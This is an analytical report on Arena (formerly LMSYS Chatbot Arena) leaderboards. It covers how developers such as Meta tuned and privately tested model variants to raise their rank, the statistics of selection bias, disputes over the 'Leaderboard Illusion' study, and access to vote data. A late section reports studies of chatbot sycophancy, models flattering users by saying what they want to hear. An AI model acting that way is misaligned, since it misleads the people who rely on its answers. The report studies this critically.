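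Other AI tests have had worse conflicts of interest. OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, but this became public only later. According to ZDNet Korea, the company could see all the problems and answers except a held-out set, and its o3 model scored 25.3% when no other model had passed 2%. ZDNet Korea calls this cheating, though access to the answers doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on them. A customer would find it harder to get the same advantage on Arena, because visitors keep writing new questions.

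Some of Arena's critics sell to the same customers. Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive, told TechCrunch that the company competes "for the same dollar" as firms such as Surge AI, which has called for leaders who put accuracy above marketing.

### Does rank still matter in late 2026?

Arena's revenue is a poor guide to the influence of its public ranking. Developers might buy evaluations to improve their rank, but they might also buy them to find out what annoys their users, and those sales could grow even if nobody read the ranking.

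Reporters now have other ways to check a launch. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* used the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Large 4 scored 38, the highest for any model outside the United States and China, but at least five Chinese open models scored higher. The article also gave the cost of running each model on the index's tasks, which was $1.13 for Large 4 at list price and $0.13 for the highest-scoring open model, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro. Those figures are more useful to a company choosing a model than a place in a chat ranking.

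Arena is moving in the same direction. In spring 2026 it launched Agent Mode, where models carry out longer tasks, and it has since added measures of factual accuracy and alignment. By June, Agent Mode was handling more than 5 million turns a month and growing by about 10% a week. That was still small compared with the 60 million monthly conversations the company had claimed for the whole site in January.

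A high Arena rank probably still helps a developer promote a general chatbot, because the claim is easy to understand and the press repeats it. It probably matters less for models sold mainly to write code or defend networks, since their buyers can look for results on those tasks. No one has measured the effect on sales, so this judgement rests on a few launches and the incentives involved.

More tests also give developers more chances to rank first on one and advertise that result. Mistral advertised Large 4's score of about 82% on one Artificial Analysis security test as the highest of any model. On the other two tests in the same security index, Large 4 scored 51% and 16%, the lowest of the seven models that Tom's Hardware compared.

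## Do developers tune models for the leaderboard?

Developers have several ways to raise a model's rank besides making it more capable. They can test many versions on the site and release whichever scores best, train a model to write the sort of answer that voters like, or submit one version to the leaderboard and give the public another. Meta appears to have done all three with its Llama 4 models in spring 2025. Google and Amazon also tested many versions, but there is much less evidence that other developers train models specifically for the leaderboard.

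### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, in early April 2025. In the launch text, which Willison reproduced in *Llama 4*, the company advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena for "an experimental chat version", which was different from the version people could download. That score put the experimental version second on the leaderboard, according to Singh and colleagues.

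LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, with the prompts, answers and votes. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In LMArena's analyses, length had the strongest association with winning, and emojis made almost no difference.

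The platform also tested the version that people could download. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that it ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and quotes an 11 April post that put it 32nd. The gap between second and 32nd place is the best public evidence of how much tuning for chat can change a rank, although the two versions may have differed in other ways.

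Meta said it had optimised the experimental version for conversation, that it tries out many versions of its models, and that it was curious to see what developers would do with the open one. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* calls this reply somewhat evasive. It also notes in Meta's favour that the platform did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. But Meta did not tell readers that the score belonged to a model they couldn't download.

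LMArena replied that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to suit human preference. It said Meta's reading of the rules did not match what it expected from developers, and promised to update the rules.

A few weeks later, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that it was "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of Maverick that could be "way at the top", as Willison quotes him in *25 posts tagged "chatbot-arena"*. He said the released version ranked lower because it had no such tuning. He also said that many benchmarks are easy to game and often favour uses unlike what ordinary people do with Meta's products. Over the previous year, he said, Meta had tried to base more of its development on what users of its own assistant value.

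Zuckerberg's remarks are strong evidence that Meta tuned a model to rank high, because he runs the company. He didn't say how much leaderboards had influenced Meta's earlier models, though the decision to rely more on its own users suggests that outside rankings had some influence. He also had a reason to play down the leaderboard after the released model did badly on it. Weeks earlier, Meta had considered the ranking important enough to advertise the tuned version's score.

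### Counting the private variants

Singh and colleagues tried to count the unreleased models developers were testing. Between January and March 2025, their script opened 5,864 battles on the site and asked the two unnamed models who they were. It then asked something trivial, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie. The platform discards votes when a model reveals its identity, so the script should not have affected the ranking.

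Based on the models' replies, Singh and colleagues attributed 27 private variants to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. They found another 16 Meta variants on the separate leaderboard for questions about images, bringing Meta's total to 43. They found no private variants from university laboratories. Another 14 models never gave a usable answer about who had made them.

A model can be wrong about who made it. For example, LMArena was testing its own systems, which pass each prompt to a suitable chatbot, and these said they were ChatGPT, trained by OpenAI. Singh and colleagues recognised them by their code names. Another company's model built on Llama could also have named Meta. Seven of Meta's 27 variants were identified from four replies or fewer, so the exact number is uncertain, but 14 others named Llama or Meta at least 20 times each. In its published reply, LMArena disputed several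 of the study's other figures but not this count.

Meta was preparing a launch during these months, which probably makes it look more unusual than it was. Singh and colleagues may have missed variants from developers that launched models at other times of the year. They suspect that Google was testing several versions in November 2024. Google's Gemini-Exp-1114 took first place on the 14th, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o-latest replaced it on the 20th, and Google regained the lead a day later with Gemini-Exp-1121. Google is unlikely to have developed Gemini-Exp-1121 from scratch in a week, but that doesn't establish that it tested other versions and dropped them because of their scores.

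Meta's 27 variants would have given it many scores to choose from, but Singh and colleagues could not see those scores either, so they don't know whether the experimental Maverick scored highest.

### How much can luck add?

Every score contains some random error, so equally good versions of a model will get different scores. A developer who publishes only the highest score will tend to overstate how good the model is.

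Singh and colleagues prove that this always inflates the expected score. Let F(x) be the probability that one version scores x or less. If N versions are equally good and their errors are independent, the probability that all of them score x or less is F(x) multiplied by itself N times, or F(x)ᴺ. The average gain from reporting the best score is then

$$E[\text{best of } N] - E[\text{one version}] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left( F(x) - F(x)^N \right) dx$$

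A probability between 0 and 1 gets smaller when multiplied by itself, so the gain is positive whenever the scores contain any random variation.

The size of the gain depends on the standard error, the typical size of the random error in a score. Suppose it is 15 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 29 points either way. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest-scoring of 10 versions will on average score 23 points too high (1.54 standard errors), and the highest-scoring of 27 will score 30 points too high (2.00 standard errors).

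A standard error of 15 points is large for a published Arena score. When battles are close to even, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a standard error of about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes. (This ignores ties and any uncertainty about the opponents' scores.) An error of 15 points therefore corresponds to only about 540 votes per version. The table gives the average number of points that luck adds to the best score:

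| Equally good versions tested | 540 votes each | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 23 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 30 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 34 | 25 | 14 |

At Arena's minimum of 1,000 votes, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions would on average gain 22 points from luck, more than the October 2026 leader's 18-point margin over the runner-up.

### The dispute over the size of the effect

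Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on the real site. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, without telling the platform they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

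LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' scores did not differ meaningfully. It reported 1069, plus or minus 27, and 1054, with a margin of 18 on one side and 22 on the other. If the upper margin comes first, as is usual, the ranges are 1042 to 1096 and 1032 to 1072, which overlap widely. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives slightly different figures for the same test, 1069 (+19/−23) and 1052 (+21/−22), and those ranges also overlap.

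LMArena is right that a 17-point gap is ordinary random variation. With margins of this size, two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average. But Singh and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on a real difference between the copies, because a developer who could publish the score of 1069 and withhold the 1052 would gain from chance alone. The gap between the two Aya-Vision-32B versions is harder to attribute to chance. It is a little over twice its standard error, so voters probably did prefer one version, although their intervals also overlap slightly.

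The two sides disagreed more sharply about the simulations. Singh and colleagues originally claimed that private testing could add about 100 points. *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical response, objects that their simulation included no battles. It drew scores at random from a bell curve, so the result depended entirely on the width the researchers chose. LMArena ran its own simulation of identical submissions, starting from real voting data, and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The formula behind the table gives 14, so LMArena's figure is plausible for luck alone at that number of votes.

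In a May 2025 revision of the paper, Singh and colleagues simulated battles, calculated scores from them, and reported a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants. A summary box in the same version still lists a gain of about 100 points from testing ten. The two figures can't both be right, because testing more variants can't lower the expected best score. Singh and colleagues also added the confidence intervals for the real submissions but kept their conclusion that a developer could benefit from submitting identical models.

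The paper discloses that several of the researchers work at Cohere. They began the study after noticing that Cohere's Aya Expanse seemed to appear in fewer battles than rivals' closed models. Cohere could benefit if LMArena restricted its larger competitors, which is a good reason to be careful with the disputed simulation, but the proof that selection inflates scores doesn't depend on who wrote it. LMArena also had a business interest in defending its ranking, since it was forming a company at the time.

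### Choosing a version that voters like better

A gain of 50 points from 20 variants is too large to be luck if each variant has thousands of votes. The gain makes more sense if some variants really are better than others, as Singh and colleagues assumed in their simulation. A developer nearing a launch often has several candidates that are good at different tasks, and testing them on Arena helps it find the one voters like best.

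Suppose the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points and each measured score has a standard error of 15. The measured scores will have a standard deviation of 25, because independent variation combines as √(20² + 15²). On average, the variant with the highest measured score will score 50 points above the typical one. About 32 of those points will be a real advantage with Arena's voters, and the other 18 will be luck.

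New votes will gradually remove the 18 points but not the 32. LMArena considers the lasting gain a benefit of private testing, since "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job". Arena similarly tells users in its FAQ that their feedback can influence which models go forward.

However, the 32 points measure only what Arena's voters prefer. If they favour a variant because it gives longer answers, the developer may release a wordier model to everyone, including people who prefer shorter answers. Picking the winning variant is enough to carry the voters' tastes into the released model, even if the developer trains on none of their votes. The effect grows when there are more variants to choose from and they differ more.

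LMArena argued that it is "a positive thing" if testing helps developers optimise for millions of people's preferences (statement quoted in The Decoder, *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims*). Whether it is positive depends on how closely those people's preferences resemble the wider public's.

### Training for the leaderboard

Outside Meta, the most specific allegation of training for a leaderboard concerns xAI's Grok 3. According to a brief account by AI CERTs, Business Insider reported in July 2025 on contractor projects meant to raise the model's coding rank. Workers on Scale AI's Outlier platform allegedly supplied prompts that resembled those on WebDev Arena, LMArena's leaderboard for building web pages. Critics called this "hillclimbing", meaning repeated small changes aimed at a higher test score. LMArena's chief executive replied that collecting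 data through contractors is a normal part of model development.

This evidence is second-hand, and even if the account is accurate, it doesn't show how much the work changed Grok's answers. Training on realistic requests for web pages could make a model better at building them, no matter who judges the results. It would be more worrying if WebDev Arena's voters rated the model higher after the training but other people who build web pages did not.

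OpenAI tested a private variant called gpt4o-lmsys-0315a-ev3-text, named after the research group that launched the leaderboard. OpenAI may have made this version specially for the site, but the name could equally be a label for the copy it sent there. When ChatGPT-4o-latest reached second place in March 2025, OpenAI said the update was better at coding and following detailed instructions, and used fewer emojis. A model can evidently climb the ranking while using less of the decoration that people associate with the leaderboard.

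Developers train chatbots on people's preferences whether or not they care about Arena, because they want customers to like the answers. A friendly, heavily formatted style is therefore weak evidence that a developer was aiming at the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues showed that training on Arena conversations can improve results on a test made from Arena prompts, but they did not show that any particular developer had done this to gain rank. Maverick is a stronger case because there were two versions to compare and Zuckerberg said his team had tuned one of them.

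### The rules in late 2026

LMArena rejected the study's claim that it had an "unstated policy" on private testing, noting that its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But in the same reply it promised that a future version would state explicitly that every developer may test several variants. Singh and colleagues say they did not learn that some companies were doing this until they talked to the organisers in November 2024. So the general practice was public, but some developers may not have known that they could submit more than one version at a time.

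LMArena also denied favouring large companies. It said any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. Some of those nine were the study's own experiments, and Cohere had tested no private variants before then.

The 27 October 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* now explicitly allows developers to test multiple variants, "subject to our system's constraints". Arena sets no fixed limit, though Singh and colleagues had suggested a maximum of three at a time for each developer. It shares the results privately, and a developer may withdraw a variant before testing ends.

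Arena has done more about lucky scores. In its 2025 reply, Arena said it planned to label a score "provisional" only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, and to keep the label until the released model had 2,000 new votes. The current "preliminary" label applies regardless of how many variants the developer tested, but Arena promises to wait for "enough" new votes without giving a number.

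If Arena keeps counting a model's early votes, new votes reduce the effect of luck on its score more slowly. Suppose the best of 27 variants gained 22 points from luck in its first 1,000 votes. After 2,000 more votes, its combined score would still be about 7 points too high. Counting only the new votes would remove this bias.

Arena has also added rules aimed at cases like Maverick. In September 2025, LMArena listed only models that were already available to the public. By April 2026, Arena also let a developer publish a score when it made a model available early on the site. The developer must confirm in writing that this is the same model it intends to release, and the public release must follow within two weeks. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the ranking until Arena can test it again.

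Arena doesn't explain how it would detect a difference. It can run an open-weight model itself, but a closed model stays on its developer's servers, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the developer has changed it. The April 2026 rules also let developers choose a public model's system prompt, the standing instructions that can change its tone and formatting without any training. The October version leaves out this permission but doesn't ban the practice.

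When the study came out, Willison proposed a simpler remedy in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025). He wanted a footnote for the top model stating how many variants its developer had tested and what the others had scored. He was disappointed by LMArena's reply that it publishes only the released model's score, because hiding the other scores lets a developer pick the best one unnoticed. Arena's October 2026 rules still don't require this disclosure, so readers of that month's table couldn't tell how many versions of Gemini 4 Argon Google had tested.

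## Are the conversations and votes used to train models?

Google and Nvidia have disclosed training models on prompts that people typed into Arena, whose terms also allow developers to use the votes. It is much harder to establish whether any leading chatbot was trained on votes, because developers rarely publish a full list of their training data.

### How data reaches developers

A developer that runs its model on its own servers receives every prompt the model answers in a battle. It doesn't see the rival answer or the vote unless the platform shares them. Singh and colleagues had access to Cohere's records of this traffic, which held 567,319 requests from Arena over about six months ending in April 2025.

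If another company hosts the model, its developer may never see these requests and has to ask the platform for data. In its March 2024 policy, LMSYS promised the developer of an unreleased model its rating and a sample of up to 20% of the votes. LMArena kept that limit in a later edition, the *Chatbot Arena Policy*. According to Singh and colleagues, developers could also request 20% of the data on their public models. Cohere received 43,729 battles this way, with the full conversations, for the year to March 2025.

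Arena states in its April 2026 policy that it gives developers conversation data from tests of their unreleased models "to help them improve their models".

Conversations might also be used for training through paid evaluations. Arena says in its FAQ that it may share conversations in "private evaluations with model providers" and that its paid service helps customers improve future products. It doesn't say there how much of the raw data a customer receives or whether the customer may train on it.

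### What voters agree to

Under Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement*, last revised in February 2026, people own what they type and the answers they get, but they give Arena a permanent, irrevocable licence to use this material, earn money from it and pass those rights to others. They also acknowledge that the companies supplying the models may use it to improve their own products. The agreement's definition of this material covers prompts, answers and other content but does not mention votes.

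Arena's *Privacy Policy* allows Arena to share votes with AI developers for "evaluating, improving, and developing" those companies' products. Under the same terms, Arena can share records of whether someone highlighted or copied an answer, from which a developer could infer what a person found useful even if that person never voted. Arena says it doesn't necessarily control what developers do with the data.

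Arena promises in its FAQ to remove identifying details before it shares data publicly or with developers. But it warns in its privacy policy that published data may include personal information, so people shouldn't type anything they want to keep private. For research, Arena generally relies on what European law calls "legitimate interests" rather than separate consent. Europeans may object to that use, but an objection would do little about a model that a developer had already trained.

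Arena disclosed less in an earlier version of the FAQ, from 2025. It mentioned posting conversations online but did not mention sending them privately to developers, although its published policy had provided for that since March 2024. A voter who read only the FAQ could reasonably have thought that votes were used only for the ranking and public research.

### The public datasets

Anyone can download some of the data. These are the main text releases from 2023 to 2025:

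| Release | When people wrote the prompts | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena Conversations | April to June 2023 | 33,000 battles | Prompts, both answers, votes |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | April to August 2023 | 1 million conversations | Prompts and answers, no votes |
| Prediction contest set | Released in 2024 | 57,477 battles | Prompts, both answers, votes |
| Voting log | May 2023 to August 2024 | 1.8 million battles | Votes, model names and topic labels, no text |
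| Human Preference 100k | June to August 2024 | 106,000 battles | Prompts, both answers, votes |
| Human Preference 140k | April to July 2025 | 135,634 battles | Prompts, both answers, votes |

LMSYS-Chat-1M includes ordinary chats with a single model, so many of the people who wrote its prompts never voted on the answers. The four releases with both text and votes contain at most about 330,000 battles, a tiny fraction of the 82 million votes that Arena claimed across all tasks by June 2026. Singh and colleagues also found that the platform removes battles involving private variants before publishing its data, so outsiders can't study the votes on models that developers tested and dropped.

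The licences treat prompts and answers differently. In the first release, anyone may reuse the prompts if they credit the source, but the answers are for non-commercial use only. In the Human Preference sets, the answers remain subject to the terms of the companies whose models generated them, several of which forbid using that output to build competing models. LMSYS-Chat-1M's own licence allows commercial use but bars users from passing the dataset on. A company that wants to avoid legal trouble therefore has good reason to take the prompts and write new answers.

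### Training on prompts and training on votes

Google trained Gemma 2, a family of open-weight models released in 2024, using the prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M but not the answers, according to the models' technical report. Nvidia also used prompts from that dataset to train Nemotron-4 340B, another open-weight model from 2024. It had language models write new answers and, where it needed preference data, used automatic judges to choose between them.

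Training on prompts copies the users' choice of subjects. If 30% of the prompts are about programming, the model is trained heavily on programming. But the developer decides what a good answer looks like, whether through its own staff, paid raters or another model. It could reward short, plain answers even if Arena's voters would have preferred long ones with headings.

Training on votes copies the voters' judgments too. The usual method is to train a reward model on the votes with the Bradley-Terry formula, which here scores individual answers instead of whole models. After training on many votes, the reward model gives higher scores to whatever voters tended to choose, whether that was accuracy, length or bold text, and a chatbot trained to get high scores will produce more of it.

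A developer could also train a model to imitate only the winning answers. The model would then copy some of the voters' taste, along with the style of the models that won.

The clearest examples of training on votes are models that predict preferences or choose between chatbots, rather than chatbots themselves. The 57,477 battles in the table came from a 2024 contest on Google's Kaggle platform, where entrants built models to predict which answer a voter had picked. Arena's own researchers trained Prompt-to-Leaderboard on votes to predict how models would rank on a particular prompt, and used it as a router to send each prompt to a suitable chatbot. According to Sacra's investment research note *Arena Public Evaluation Infrastructure*, Arena trained a later router, Max, on more than 5 million votes, though that figure needs confirmation from Arena. A router can match voters' taste by picking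 the model they would probably like best, without changing how any model writes.

Developers can also use the data without training on it directly. Singh and colleagues point out that a company could study the mix of prompts to decide how much coding or Russian text to include in its training data, or generate thousands of similar prompts from a small sample. A technical report might not list either practice as use of Arena data.

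A developer can also simulate the contest without human voters. *Arena Learning* (2024) used simulated battles between models to choose training data for the WizardLM-β models. Over several rounds, the 7-billion-parameter version's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test of chat answers, rose from 8.2% to 34.2%. The method needed 33,700 training examples instead of the original 90,000 because it concentrated on the prompts the model handled worst. An automated judge picks the winners in such a system, so the training data reflects human voters' preferences only to the extent that the judge's choices match theirs.

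### Which developers receive the most data?

Singh and colleagues estimated how much data each developer could have received from the platform by April 2025. They started from about 3 million votes. Each battle involves two models, so this meant about 6 million requests to models. They then used the platform's published counts of how many battles each model had fought, and added up the counts by developer:

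| Developer or group | Share of the data |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
| All closed models, including those from OpenAI and Google | 61.4% |
| 83 open-weight models | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open-source models | 8.9% |

Together, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic had 62.8%, which was 68 times the combined share of several leading university and non-profit laboratories.

These figures are shares of all the places in battles. Each battle has two places, and a developer sees the prompt if its model fills either one. If the site had paired models at random, OpenAI would have seen the prompts from about 37% of battles (1 − 0.796²), and Google from about 35%.

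But the estimate measures only what passed through each developer's models, not what the developer stored or used. It also probably overstates what some developers of open-weight models received, because a company that publishes its model for others to host doesn't automatically get the prompts. The real gap between closed and open developers may therefore have been wider than the table shows.

LMArena objected to the claim that open-source models had only 8.8% of the data, because that figure left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. LMArena calculated that all open models together had 40.9%. The paper's current figures for open-source and open-weight models add up to 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's total. In its published reply, LMArena did not dispute the estimates for OpenAI and Google.

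Several of the platform's decisions affected these shares. One was how often it chose each model for battles. To measure this, Singh and colleagues used the battles their script had opened between January and March 2025 and found each developer's busiest model on its busiest day:

| Developer | Model | Sampled battles that day | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | enigma (private variant) | 52 of 152 | 34.2% |
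| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 preview | 34 of 100 | 34.0% |
| xAI | anonymous-test (private variant) | 22 of 100 | 22.0% |
| Meta | gaia (private variant) | 27 of 151 | 17.9% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 29 of 179 | 16.2% |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | 23 of 182 | 12.6% |
| Allen Institute for AI | Tülu 3 8B | 6 of 175 | 3.4% |
| Reka | margherita-plain (private variant) | 5 of 151 | 3.3% |

The differences are large, but this comparison exaggerates them. Each figure comes from a small sample, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points for GPT-4.5. Choosing the highest day also favours days when chance pushed the figure up, and a developer with many models has more chances to get a high one. Singh and colleagues criticise the same selection effect in private testing. Even so, chance can't plausibly explain a gap between 3% and 34%.

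LMArena said it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. New models also got extra battles, and the GPT-4.5 sample came from the day after its release. Both practices are sensible for a site that wants visitors to return and needs votes on new models quickly, but they give the most data to developers that already have strong models and release new ones often.

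Providers that enter more models also receive more data. Singh and colleagues report that Cohere's share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4% when it went from one private variant to three.

Developers stop getting data from a model's battles once it is retired. Of 243 public models, 205 had almost stopped appearing in battles by March and April 2025, though the platform's code listed only 47 as retired. The share of models retired, officially or not, was 80% for closed models, 87.8% for open-weight models and 89% for open-source ones. That gap is modest, and much of it could reflect which models were older or weaker. To address the lack of notice, LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly, and Arena now keeps a public list of them.

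### Does training on Arena data raise a model's score?

Singh and colleagues tested this by training three copies of the 7-billion-parameter base model that Cohere uses for its Command family, each on a different mixture of data. A base model has learned to continue text but not yet to behave like a chatbot. The researchers taught the copies chatbot behavior by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers.

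One copy was trained on no Arena data, one on a mixture with 30% and one on a mixture with 70%. The rest of each mixture came from Cohere's own examples of instruction following, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. Training was otherwise identical, with about 1,300 steps of 128 examples each, or roughly 166,000 examples including any repeats. The researchers did not try to find the best mixture or settings.

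They then tested all three on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts that the platform's team had selected from Arena. For each prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4o compared the model's answer with one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. No people voted. The researchers chose this test because its rankings of models have a reported 98.6% correlation with Arena's. They also tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects:

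| Arena data in the mixture | Win rate on ArenaHard | Correct answers on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, the 112% gain widely quoted from the paper. On Arena's scale, that increase against the same opponent would be worth about 204 points. Most of the improvement came from the first 30% of Arena data, or about 50,000 examples.

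Results on MMLU barely changed, and Singh and colleagues concluded that the gains were specific to Arena. MMLU is a weak test of that conclusion because its multiple-choice questions mostly measure what a model knows. Learning to write better chat answers might not raise a model's score, even if people everywhere preferred the new answers. Everyday chat requests from another source would have been a better test.

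LMArena raised a different objection, that a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge does not represent Arena, so the experiment provides no evidence of a 112% gain there. LMArena is right that the result should not be read as a predicted gain on the leaderboard. The reported correlation was for rankings of different models, and it may not hold for a model trained on the same kind of prompts as the test, because that training could raise the model's win rate with GPT-4o more than with voters.

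The result could also have causes that have little to do with voters' taste. Singh and colleagues describe the Arena portion only as samples from Arena battles and don't specify whether the answers won, lost or were newly written. If the answers came from the models in those battles, much stronger chatbots probably wrote many of them, and a small model can improve by copying a stronger one wherever the prompts came from. The other mixture may also have contained little ordinary conversation, in which case realistic chats from any website might have helped as much. To separate these effects, researchers could have a single model write all the answers, then compare Arena prompts with prompts from another chat service. To measure the effect of the votes, they could train one copy of a model on winning answers and another on answers chosen at random from the same battles.

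Singh and colleagues think their experiment understates the advantage of large developers, which may have five to ten times as much Arena data. But most of the gain came from fewer examples than the 106,000 battles in the public Human Preference 100k set, so a small laboratory could try something similar if the licences on the answers allow it. Large developers have a clearer advantage in getting new prompts as people write them, because recent data should predict the next month's battles better than a year-old public set.

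Singh and colleagues think developers probably use Arena data to gain an advantage, given the rewards for a high rank. That is a reasonable guess, since some developers have the data and permission to use it. However, the experiment tested only Cohere's model, so it shows that a model can adapt to this kind of test, not that OpenAI, Google or anyone else trained one to do so. A developer with the same data might have used it only to find questions its chatbot got wrong.

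## Do these voters set the style of widely used models?

Critics of pairwise leaderboards worry that a small group of enthusiasts decides how everybody's chatbot writes. That would require five things to be true:

1. The voters are a narrow group.
2. Their votes reward a recognisable style, such as long, friendly answers full of lists and bold text.
3. Developers optimise their models for those votes.
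4. The style carries over into the models that developers release.
5. The wider public would have chosen differently, or had no say.

There is some evidence for the first three. Arena's users seem to include far more software developers than the public does, longer answers win more often, and Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 Maverick to rank high. But none of this shows that voters' taste has influenced the chatbots most people use.

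### Who makes the argument

Surge AI makes the boldest claim about Arena's influence. It says the whole industry optimises for Arena and so produces models "optimized for hallucination-plus-formatting". Its main example is the tuned Maverick, which answered "what time is it?" with bulleted options, bold text and emojis.

Goedecke thinks the problem is that people can no longer tell which of two strong models is better. He asked the site about Lord Cornwallis's policies in British India, got two long answers that broadly agreed, and couldn't say which was better. He argues that people in that position judge by style instead. Someone trying to fix a bug will judge differently, because the model that gets the code working fastest usually pads its answers least.

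Landgrebe and Smith (2026) conclude in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to "typical users on typical queries". They rely on Singh and colleagues' study and add no data of their own.

None of these critics blames an unusual group of voters. Surge AI compares Arena to asking "the average Internet user" to choose a doctor, and Landgrebe and Smith also have typical users in mind. If they are right, a vote by the general public would reward much the same style, and the problem would be quick side-by-side voting, whoever does it. The charge that a self-selected group imposes its taste on everyone else requires evidence that other people voting in the same way would choose differently.

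### Have models become wordier?

Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, tested 76 models on 304 English prompts that need only a short answer, such as the name of the largest planet in the solar system. They wrote the shortest sufficient answer to each prompt and counted how many extra characters each model produced, ignoring formatting symbols. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, was the tersest overall, averaging 23 extra characters across three kinds of prompt, compared with 51 for GPT-4 and 87 for GPT-5.2. On factual questions alone, though, GPT-5 was terser than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

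Among the 57 models with known release dates, newer ones tended to write slightly more, with a correlation of 0.21. Release date accounts for about 4% of the variation in excess length. If length and date were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would still occur by chance more than one time in ten.

Other measurements show larger increases. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) compared the length of models' answers with the length of the target answers in several datasets. OpenAI's GPT-3 family mostly wrote one to three times the target length, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2 mostly wrote three to ten times, and Llama 3.1 often wrote more than ten times. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that average output length on benchmark questions grew about 2.2-fold a year for ordinary models and 5-fold for reasoning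 models, which work through a problem before answering.

Developers have good reason to allow longer answers to benchmark questions regardless of what voters prefer, because working through the steps often produces more correct answers. Borisov and colleagues' test is more relevant to the critique because it covers cases where one word is enough and extra text has little use. It also shows the weakest trend.

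### Have models become more alike?

If one crowd were pulling every developer towards the same style, models should have become more similar in the features that win votes. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, measured this for five open-weight families, including Google's Gemma and IBM's Granite. They took one model from each family for each year from 2024 to 2026 and collected at least 30 answers per model to each of 279 open-ended prompts. The table shows how the average difference between models changed over the period:

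| Feature | Change in the difference between models |
|---|---|
| Whether the answer uses lists | −39.8% |
| Paragraph density | −22.3% |
| Density of lists | −21.1% |
| Use of headers | +8.0% (within the margin of error) |
| Length | +31.5% |
| Opening phrases | +85.1% |
| Closing phrases | +169.0% |

The result for lists fits the critique, but the result for length does not, even though length had the strongest association with winning in LMSYS's analysis of style. The convergence on lists also doesn't show whether models are using more lists or fewer, because models would also become more alike if they all stopped using them.

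Qiu and colleagues warn that no single factor can explain these trends, since the models' size and design changed too. Their comparison over time also leaves out closed models such as ChatGPT and Claude, which may have changed in other ways. Models hadn't settled on one style by 2025. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) found that some used headings and nested bullet points extensively, while others used very little formatting.

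### Have models become more flattering?

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) wrote 60 opening messages in which a person describes a decision and says which way they are leaning. They sent these to 54 models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy in newer models.

Flattery is hard to separate from length. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of several generations of Google's Gemini models, found that longer answers tended to get higher sycophancy scores, with a correlation of 0.18 overall and above 0.5 for two types of prompt. The judges may have been reacting to length, or longer answers may contain more praise. The relationship reversed for prompts that invited praise of the user, because the most flattering answers were short and effusive.

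None of these studies recorded how much each developer had used leaderboard votes or private testing, so they can't attribute a change in style to either. A more useful study would compare style changes across developers. If leaderboards caused the changes, they should be largest at companies such as Meta and Google, which tested many private variants, and smallest at university laboratories, for which Singh and colleagues found none.

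### Training text and example answers

Some of the style probably comes from the text models are trained on. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) links both list-heavy answers and frequent em dashes to training on Markdown, a simple notation that uses symbols to mark headings, lists and bold text. The paper describes the em dash as a formatting habit that persists when someone tells the model to stop formatting. If so, the tendency could exist before anyone votes, though votes might strengthen it.

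Qiu and colleagues also compared successive stages of training in two openly documented projects, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. Many of the differences in openings, wording and formatting became pronounced during supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Later training on preferences strengthened some of these habits and weakened others.

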